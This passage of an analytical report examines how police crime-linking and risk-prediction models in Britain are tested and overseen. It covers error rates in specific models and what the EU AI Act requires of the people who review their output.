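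| Method | Linked pairs found, of 18 | Unlinked pairs flagged, of 348 | Flagged pairs that were linked | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one similarity measure | 5 | 43 | 10.4% | 84.7% |
| Logistic regression, six measures | 2 | 38 | 5.0% | 85.2% |
| Elastic net | 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 95.1% |
| Random forest | 12 | 193 | 5.9% | 45.6% |
| XGBoost | 13 | 156 | 7.7% | 56.0% |
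| Chosen support vector machine | 15 | 190 | 7.3% | 47.3% |

Elastic net has the best accuracy but is nearly useless. A program that never flagged anything would also have scored 95.1%. Judd and colleagues preferred the model that found the most linked pairs, which makes sense if missing a victim is much worse than a wasted enquiry. But XGBoost found only two fewer linked pairs, a difference that could easily be luck, and it wrongly flagged 34 fewer pairs.

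The chosen model found 83% of the linked pairs, but there were only 18, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 96%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the researchers also used those 18 pairs to choose among the twelve methods. They split the data by pair rather than by offender, so the same victim's report could be paired with one report in training and another in the test. A stricter test would hold back every crime by certain offenders until the model was finished.

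Because Judd and colleagues published their full results, readers can also find mistakes in the paper. The text gives the number of false links as 158, but the table shows 190, and 158 is the number of unlinked pairs that the model correctly left unlinked. The researchers also write that their model identified seven more suspects than logistic regression and could have prevented the theft of £11,830. By their own count, the model identified ten suspects and logistic regression identified five. With five extra suspects, the amount would be £8,450.

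Nobody could count the mistakes for the 300 unsolved frauds. The researchers grouped the victims by likely offender and got 3, 84 or 143 suspects, depending on one setting. They chose the setting that gave 84 because it produced about 3.6 victims per suspect, the same as in the solved cases. The similarity is therefore no evidence that the groups are right, though the researchers later describe it as reassuring.

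### Explaining a result and testing a model

Judd and colleagues also rated the methods on two principles from a 2023 covenant on AI by Britain's police chiefs. A method is "Explainable" if it can show how it reached a result and what the result means, and "Transparent" if outside experts can examine, understand and test it. The researchers rated ordinary regression adequate on both. They rated the support vector machine moderate on transparency and limited on explainability, but adding SHAP, a technique for estimating how much each feature contributed, raised its explainability to moderate.

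A program can be easy to explain without being open to testing, and vice versa. One program might print "same method of entry, 400 metres apart" beside each link but come with a contract that forbids independent testing. Its results would be easy to explain, but its error rate would be unknown. Another might be too complicated for anyone to interpret, but a university could still measure how often it is wrong if the force let it run the program on thousands of solved pairs. A lawyer contesting one link would probably prefer the first program, while a police force deciding whether to buy one should prefer the second.

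SHAP identified the total amount stolen and a male suspect as the features that most influenced the romance-fraud model's scores. SHAP doesn't show whether those scores were accurate, and across all cut-offs this model ranked linked pairs no better than chance.

The ratings also apply to methods in general, and a force can make even simple regression untestable by keeping poor records. Judd and colleagues list several ways a method can become untestable, such as using private or outdated software, or not setting a fixed "seed", a number that makes a program's random steps repeatable.

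### The error in the Most Serious Violence model

The National Data Analytics Solution (NDAS) was a Home Office project, led by West Midlands Police, to build models for forces across the country. One model, Most Serious Violence, scored people already known to the police. It was supposed to predict which of them would commit a first serious violent offence with a gun or knife within two years.

The National Data Analytics Solution's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) claimed that of every 100 people the model put at high risk, 54 in the West Midlands and 74 in West Yorkshire had gone on to do what it predicted. The note described the model as "nearly ready" for use. It also said that a person would form their own understanding of each result before acting on it, and that inaccurate forecasts would have "minimal impact on individual rights".

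The project team had already made some sensible checks. They trained the model on data from before 2014 and tested it on data from 2015 and 2016. A forensic psychologist considered whether the warning signs fitted clinical experience. In an internal evaluation, a reviewer who had not worked on the project examined the method and results. The reviewer recommended changing the balance of the training examples, trying other methods and refining the choice of variables. None of these recommendations concerned the error that emerged a few months later.

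In March 2020 the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) notified the police's ethics committee of a coding error in the definition of the training data. The error came to light while the project was preparing to use the model and assessing the effect of changes to the model's features. The notice does not name who found it. In West Midlands Police's *Ethics Committee* (2020), a record of questions and replies, one committee member credits the team with finding flaws in its own work. So the discovery came from technical work on the data, not from officers reviewing predictions about particular people.

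The notice does not explain the error further. A common mistake of this kind is to give the model information from after the event it should predict. For example, if a man's file includes his arrest for a stabbing, the model can "predict" the stabbing very well. Testing on later years does not expose the mistake if the test data uses the same faulty definition.

That July, the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) described the true precision as "significantly lower" than 54 or 74 in 100. Futurism, citing *WIRED*, reported that it was below 20%. At that rate, more than 80 of every 100 people flagged would have been false alarms, when officers would have expected 46 or 26. An officer who followed ten flagged people would have had to wait two years to see that two or fewer had committed such an offence, instead of five or seven, and might then have attributed the difference to good preventive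 work.

The project corrected the error and changed the model's aim. The new version would predict who was likely to commit serious violence, with or without a weapon and whether or not it was a first offence. NDAS also proposed combining the model's results with lists the police already made, and tested this on past data. An imitation of the police's own method picked 65 people, 24 of whom (37%) later committed serious violence. The model rated 29 of the 65 as elevated risk, and 13 of those (45%) later committed serious violence, compared with 11 of the other 36 (31%). With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. A force that concentrated on the 29 would also have paid less attention to 11 of the 24 people who later committed serious violence.

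The West Midlands Police Ethics Committee (2020) voted unanimously to advise rejecting the project. It wanted to know how the model improved on existing decisions, why the team thought the model was accurate enough, and what would protect young people from unjust or coercive interventions. Members had already raised these concerns more than once. The National Data Analytics Solution (2022) later listed the work as paused.

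The committee also asked for error rates as numbers of people: how many the model would flag, how many of those it would flag falsely, and how many it would miss. An exchange about another NDAS model, for finding modern slavery, shows why. A member took a figure of about 60% to mean that the model would miss many cases. NDAS replied that 60.6% was the "recall", the share of slavery cases the model found, and that the cases it missed came to 17.02%. But a model that finds 60.6% of cases must miss 39.4%, so the member was right to worry. The 17.02% is probably a share of some larger total, which NDAS did not state.

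*Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)*, a study of the committee based partly on 26 interviews, notes that the police and crime commissioner publishes the committee's papers and minutes. Outsiders can therefore follow all this, whereas without those papers the public might have learned only that the project had been paused.

### The child-exploitation models in Bristol

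Avon and Somerset Police built at least 23 models, according to Wilding and Burgess. Two of them scored children's risk of sexual and criminal exploitation, using police and council records on matters such as school absence and housing. Council staff who worked with families received the results.

The models got worse when the police tried to extend them to the whole force area, which covers five councils. Agreements to share data with the other councils stalled, so the force stopped using Bristol's council data and relied on police data. One council staff member wrote that some recent victims of sexual offences scored below people who had committed burglaries. Others found that girls they knew to be victims of exploitation never appeared on the list.

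This is good evidence that reviewers can tell when a model is failing badly. But the staff could compare the scores with what they already knew about the children, and a crime analyst can rarely do that with an unsolved burglary. Checking also took so long that one person gave up. They used to go through the 30 names on the list methodically and email colleagues about the details.

The staff's suspicions could not show how often the models were wrong. In 2023 Social Finance, a non-profit that the councils had commissioned to review the project, wanted to measure this but could not, because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. Bristol had stopped using both models by June 2023, and responses to records requests suggest that neither the council nor the police recorded why. Gary Davies, who had run the joint team, says the harm was minimal because staff never relied on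 the scores, which may be true but cannot be checked without records.

The force did keep performance figures for 13 other models. Wilding and Burgess obtained the figures and asked Eticas, which had also audited VioGén, to review them. Eticas found that most of the models had low precision. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten people flagged by a burglary model would have gone on to offend. The force says it never used that model, and that an automatic process kept auditing an old file.

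A better model, in an app for managing offenders, still identified only one in three of the people who went on to offend. One in four of the people it flagged did not offend. Out of 300 future offenders, it would therefore flag 100 and miss 200, and it would also flag about 33 people who would not offend. An officer who checked only the flagged names would find that most were correct and could easily conclude that the model worked well.

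The force also compared average risk scores for white people and people of colour and found no significant difference. Eticas objected that this is not a test for discriminatory results. Two groups can have the same average score but different numbers of false alarms. Suppose the software gives two groups of 1,000 people the same average score and flags 100 in each. If 50 of those flagged in the first group go on to offend but only 25 in the second, the first group has 50 false alarms and the second has 75.

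Avon and Somerset Police's web page *Data science* explains that officers' training depends on how much they use a model, and that the force provides information on how force-wide models work. The page does not mention telling officers how often the scores are wrong. One council worker told Social Finance that they felt uncomfortable using the exploitation scores because they did not know where the numbers came from. The website also describes an ethics group that reviews every product, but a spokesperson told Wilding and Burgess that the group had never met, because no model had raised a potential ethical issue. The force is now looking for an independent party to review its models.

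### Checks that a force could afford

Several checks could have caught these problems earlier, and most of them need only solved cases and someone to do the counting.

| Check | What it can detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide crimes from solved series and see if the software finds them | Missed links | A specialist's time, but almost none from analysts |
| Plant known false links in analysts' lists | Reviewers who accept false links | Preparation, and 7 to 10 hours of reading per 100 links |
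| Retest on recent local crimes | Decline over time and differences between districts | Regular work by someone who knows statistics |
| Log the reason for each rejection | Faults that keep recurring | About 10 minutes per list of 20, if each reason takes half a minute |
| Commission an independent audit | Errors in code, training data and test design | Fees, secure access and good records |

If a force hides 100 linked crimes and the software finds 80, its true detection rate is probably between about 71% and 87%. That is precise enough to compare two products before buying one. The force should include some harder series that only DNA connected, as in a test of analysts.

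Planted links test the reviewers more than the model. The reading time in the table is based on the pace of the analysts who used LATIS. The organisers also have to remove every planted link before it reaches a detective, so someone must keep a secret list of the links and check it reliably.

Local retesting is most urgent when the data changes, as it did in Bristol. It should compare the model with whatever the police used before. West Midlands Police (2023) did this for forecasts of where knife crime would happen, and found that the model's error was on average 18% lower than that of the traditional method of marking hotspots. The force's data laboratory had earlier tried to predict violence from reports of community tension, but dropped the idea after finding that it could not do so accurately. The ethics committee commended the laboratory for this decision.

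Logged reasons help only if someone reads them together. When one analyst writes "wrong method of entry", that corrects a single record, but if forty analysts write it in the same month, they have probably found a fault in how the software reads reports. False links that everyone accepted won't show up as errors in the log, so a force also needs to plant false links to see whether analysts catch them.

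An independent audit costs the most, but it may be the only way for outsiders to find an error like the one in the violence model. It may still fail, since the internal evaluation of that model led to no recommendation about the error. Auditors need to rebuild the training and test data from the original records and check whether they get the same results. A force's contract with the maker should therefore give auditors the right to do this, and the force should keep every version of the code and data definitions.

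Police could store dated scores and check them against what they learn later, as the National Crime Agency could do with its analysts' reports. This would also help to expose a faulty test, because later information cannot leak into a prediction that has already been made. For Most Serious Violence, the check would have taken two years because the model predicted two years ahead.

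## What do law and police policy require of the reviewer?

The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee "high-risk" AI systems and sets out what those people must be able to do. These rules would probably not apply to software that only links crimes, because draft guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, leaves crime linking off the high-risk list. Software that singles out suspects is on the list, and from 2 December 2027 police forces that use it will have to give reviewers training, authority and support. The Act does not bind British police, who rely heavily on ethics committees and voluntary codes alongside general data-protection and equality law.

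### What Article 14 requires of the software

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company or public body that develops a system. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the system must enable reviewers to do. The table applies this list to the invented program that flagged 104 of 10,000 past crimes, when only four of the 104 were linked to the index offence.

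| What reviewers must be able to do | What this could mean for a crime analyst |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it goes wrong | Knowing that about 96% of flagged crimes are false links and that one true link in five never appears |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Knowing that a high score can make two crimes look more alike |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether "likely" refers to a probability or a place in the list |
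| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Rejecting any link, including the top one |
| Stop the system | Halting its use when the results look wrong |

To meet the first requirement properly, a provider would have to tell analysts how often the software's links are false. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The provider has to enable each ability only "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers and police forces could reasonably disagree about how much is enough.

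The requirement about automation bias is especially hard to enforce. A provider could try to meet it with a warning in the manual, but an analyst who knows about the bias can still accept a false link at the end of a long day. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how the Act divides responsibility for the bias between the provider and the user, and concludes that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. Context matters a great deal in police work. For example, Spanish officers seem to have relied more on VioGén's risk scores when the pandemic increased their workload, which a warning on the screen would not have reduced.

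It is also unclear how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, considers methods ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A tool like LATIS could pass a checklist because its users can compare the crimes in a matrix and reject any link, but only an experiment would show whether they reject false links.

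Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of facial recognition. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. However, this requirement does not apply to police where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Article 14 does not require either of the two people checking a match to look for new evidence, so even two separate checks might not have prevented the arrest of Angela Lipps after a false facial-recognition match.

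### What Article 26 requires of the police force

A police force that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer", and the European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of deployers. The force must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Authority should mean that an analyst can reject a link without a supervisor's permission. Support could include enough time, although Article 26 does not mention time and leaves the force free to organise its own staff. Reading the 104 flagged crimes would take a full day at the LATIS analysts' pace, so a force that allowed one hour could hardly claim to have supported its reviewer.

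The force must also monitor the system. If the force has reason to think the system presents a risk even when officers follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the regulator and stop using the system. Analysts' rejections of links could help reveal such a risk, but only if the force counts them and investigates the reasons. This duty does not require police to share sensitive operational data, so a provider might learn that many links were false without learning which details caused the errors.

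If the force controls the data that goes into the system, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. This could matter in the invented city where officers in the south write shorter burglary reports. The force could not expect an analyst to correct for the shorter reports one link at a time. It would have to improve the reports or tell the analyst that scores for southern burglaries were less reliable.

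The force must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for crime linking. If DNA showed after two years that a link was false, a force that had kept its logs for only six months might be unable to find out what the analyst had seen.

### Is crime linking banned, high-risk or neither?

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour. The ban does not cover all crime forecasting, according to *Red lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of articles from the privacy think tank FPF.

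Ordinary crime linking falls outside the ban because it compares past offences and does not assess anyone's risk of committing a crime. The hardest case is Porter's other use of his model, which is to rank known offenders as suspects in a new series of crimes. Police would have had no reason to suspect most of the people on his lists before the software ranked them.

Even so, such a ranking would probably be high-risk rather than banned. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) discuss a similar tool that looks for suspects in missing-children cases by analysing which registered sex offenders live nearby, where they have been, and what kinds of children they abused before. The Commission considers this tool high-risk but allowed when past crimes "and other verifiable facts" support the assessment. Porter's ranking also uses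 facts about past crimes, though a force could justify its use more easily with further evidence against a person.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk systems. Its law enforcement section covers tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim or of offending, lie detectors, tools that judge the reliability of evidence, and tools that profile people during an investigation. Crime linking is closest to the profiling category, but the European Commission gives a "crime-linkage system" as an example of software outside that category.

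The excluded example closely resembles KeyCrime. It compares crimes by time, place, method and descriptions of suspects, clothing and vehicles, and groups the crimes into possible series. It then produces alerts, suggested links and forecasts of future offences that do not point to a particular individual.

A good argument for leaving such a system off the list is that a link between two unsolved burglaries does not evaluate any identifiable person. The Commission takes a similar view of software that matches marks on a bullet to a database, because the software searches for similarities and does not assess how reliable the evidence is.

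The argument is weaker when police have solved one of the crimes. Suppose the software links a new burglary to one for which a court has convicted a man. The output fits the Commission's excluded example if the screen shows only a case number, but if it also shows his name, the software looks more like a tool for identifying suspects, which is high-risk. Yet an officer who sees only the number can find the name by opening the file, so the danger to the man is almost the same.

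The Commission recognises this difficulty in its example of software that looks for suspicious bank transfers. The software is outside the list if it examines only transactions, but adding names and account numbers can make it a borderline case. It becomes high-risk if it assesses personal characteristics. The Commission would also treat several AI components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person, so a provider could not avoid the rules by selling one module that links crimes and another that ranks suspects from those links.

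The draft guidelines suggest the following classifications for the kinds of software discussed so far.

| Software | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Links unsolved burglaries | Not high-risk | It does not evaluate an identifiable person |
| Maps where burglary is likely | Not high-risk | It assesses places |
| Ranks known offenders as suspects for a series | High-risk | It profiles people during an investigation |
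| Scores a woman's risk of further domestic violence | High-risk | It assesses a potential victim |
| Predicts a person's offending from personality traits alone | Banned | No verifiable facts connect the person to a crime |

The Commission explains that a provider cannot take software off the high-risk list simply by requiring a person to check its output. The Act does exempt some listed tools that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, or improve work that a person has already completed, but it never exempts tools that profile people. Makers of crime-linking software may therefore be right that their products are not high-risk, but not because officers stay in charge.

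The classification could also apply to VioGén, if a questionnaire with weighted answers counts as an AI system. The Commission calls software for assessing domestic violence a "classic example" of a tool on the list. Article 14 requires that reviewers of such a tool be able to override or reverse its output. However, Spanish officers may raise a risk level but not lower it. Spain could argue that this restriction is proportionate because a wrongly lowered score could leave a woman without protection.

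The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) for consultation in May 2026, so it could still change its position. Its *Law Enforcement* web page repeats the crime-linking example. But in the general part of the draft, the Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A police force that relies on the crime-linking example should therefore check whether its software does anything more than the example describes.

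### When the duties begin

The bans already apply, but police forces do not yet have to meet the oversight requirements for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July, amended the EU AI Act, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

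| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans, including the one on certain predictions about individuals |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including police systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards were late. The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and expected them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, while the others remained under development.

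The delay matters to police because a provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. Until a standard covers human oversight, a force buying software has no such benchmark for judging whether the provider has made effective review possible. The force could write its own requirements into the contract, such as published error rates and a test with planted false links.

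The bans became enforceable in August 2025, six months after the Commission issued guidelines on them. Around February 2026, FPF reported that no regulator had announced any enforcement.

### Does a suggested link count as a decision?

Some rules depend on whether a computer has made a decision about a person. Article 11 of the EU's 2016 directive on police data prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they harm a person's legal position or significantly affect them. A law can authorise exceptions if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Article 26 of the AI Act similarly prohibits police from relying solely on facial recognition or another biometric search of recorded material to make a decision that harms a person's legal position.

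A suggested link is probably not a decision in this sense, because it has no legal effect on anyone. Even when an analyst accepts it, two detectives may at first do no more than share their files. The decision that matters to a suspect comes later, when an officer questions, searches or arrests him.

Once a person has been involved, the police can say that the decision was not solely automated. If any involvement were enough, an analyst who accepts every suggestion could satisfy the rule on solely automated decisions with one click.

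A better test is whether the reviewer could have changed the result and had a sound basis for doing so. Article 26's requirements of competence, training, authority and support help make the reviewer able to change the result. A sound basis depends on finding independent evidence rather than only repeating the software's comparison.

The maker of the software that wrongly identified Lipps came closer to meeting this test by requiring officers to corroborate a match with evidence from outside the software. That makes its rule stronger than Article 14 on this point. But the rule is only useful if the police follow it, and it did not prevent her arrest.

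Rules about decisions also don't cover missed links. If the software ranks a true link 400th and no analyst reads that far, nobody has decided to reject it. The victims of the offender's next crime therefore have no decision to challenge, even though they may have suffered because of the software.

A suspect may also have trouble challenging a link, because a lawyer who does not know that software proposed it has no reason to ask for the score or the analyst's notes. Article 26 generally requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system has helped to make a decision about them. For police systems, the separate information rules in the 2016 directive apply instead. If crime linking is not high-risk, this part of Article 26 does not apply to it.

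### Ethics committees and voluntary rules in Britain

British police forces have developed forms of oversight that rely more on advice than on fixed legal duties. Grace (2023), in *Exploring algorithmic justice for policing data analytics in the United Kingdom*, describes the growth of police data ethics committees, codes of practice and ethical guidance. Their effect has varied. The West Midlands committee published its objections to a violence model and advised rejecting it, while the Avon and Somerset group had never met.

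Grace's account suggests that public attention can lead to police tools being reviewed or changed. The London mayor's office reviewed the police's database of suspected gang members after Amnesty International criticised it. Campaigners complained that postcodes could stand in for ethnicity in a Durham police model that scored offenders, and the force later removed them, though accounts differ about why. A Kent police tool that predicts whether an investigation will succeed has drawn much less scrutiny, even though it could make a victim's case less likely to be investigated.

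*Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a survey of British criminal justice software, describes a two-step human review of cases assessed by the Kent tool. Someone first answers eight questions about a minor assault or public order offence. The software then recommends investigating further, closing the case unless new evidence appears, or referring it to a supervisor, and the review follows. The number of review steps does not show how often a reviewer keeps open a case that the software wrongly recommended closing.

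The survey found that information about such tools was hard to obtain and often too limited for a satisfactory evaluation. It recommends that forces document what a tool is for, how it compares with other options and how they will monitor it. Crime linking could easily escape public attention, as the Kent tool did, because most suspects and victims never learn that software compared their cases.

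Britain's police chiefs also have a voluntary code, the 2023 *Covenant for Using AI in Policing*. Judd and colleagues used its principles of transparency and explainability to rate their romance-fraud models. These principles are useful to a reviewer, but they cover the software and not the reviewer's workload, so a force could satisfy both and still give an analyst 100 links to check in an afternoon.

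### Can a human reviewer become an excuse for flawed software?

Critics of human oversight worry that it makes bad software look safe. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a speaker who complained that too many people see oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is checking it. For example, the maker of the invented crime-linking program could truthfully say that an analyst validates every link, even though almost all the crimes it flags are false links.

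The arrangement can also shift blame. If a false link leads to a wrongful arrest, the maker can point to its instructions, and the force can point to the analyst who approved the link. Yet the analyst did not choose the software, set the cut-off or decide how many links to review in a day, and those choices may have made the mistake almost inevitable.

The best argument for human review is that someone must still have the power to reject a link. A named reviewer can refuse to pass on a doubtful one and later explain the decision to a court. Without a responsible reviewer, an error like the one that put a woman on an English force's most-wanted list might go uncorrected until it harmed someone.

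This reply shows that a reviewer is necessary, but not that one is enough. The critics' objection is strongest when a force uses human review in place of testing, which the AI Act does not support. Article 14 describes oversight as particularly important for risks that remain "despite the application of other requirements", so a provider of high-risk software must meet those requirements too.

If crime linking stays outside the high-risk list, however, the Act will not impose those requirements on it. The analyst may then be the main safeguard against a false link, and will have no right under Article 26 to training, authority or support. A force could provide these voluntarily. It could also make a named senior officer responsible for the software's error rate, while the analyst remains responsible for the decision on each link.
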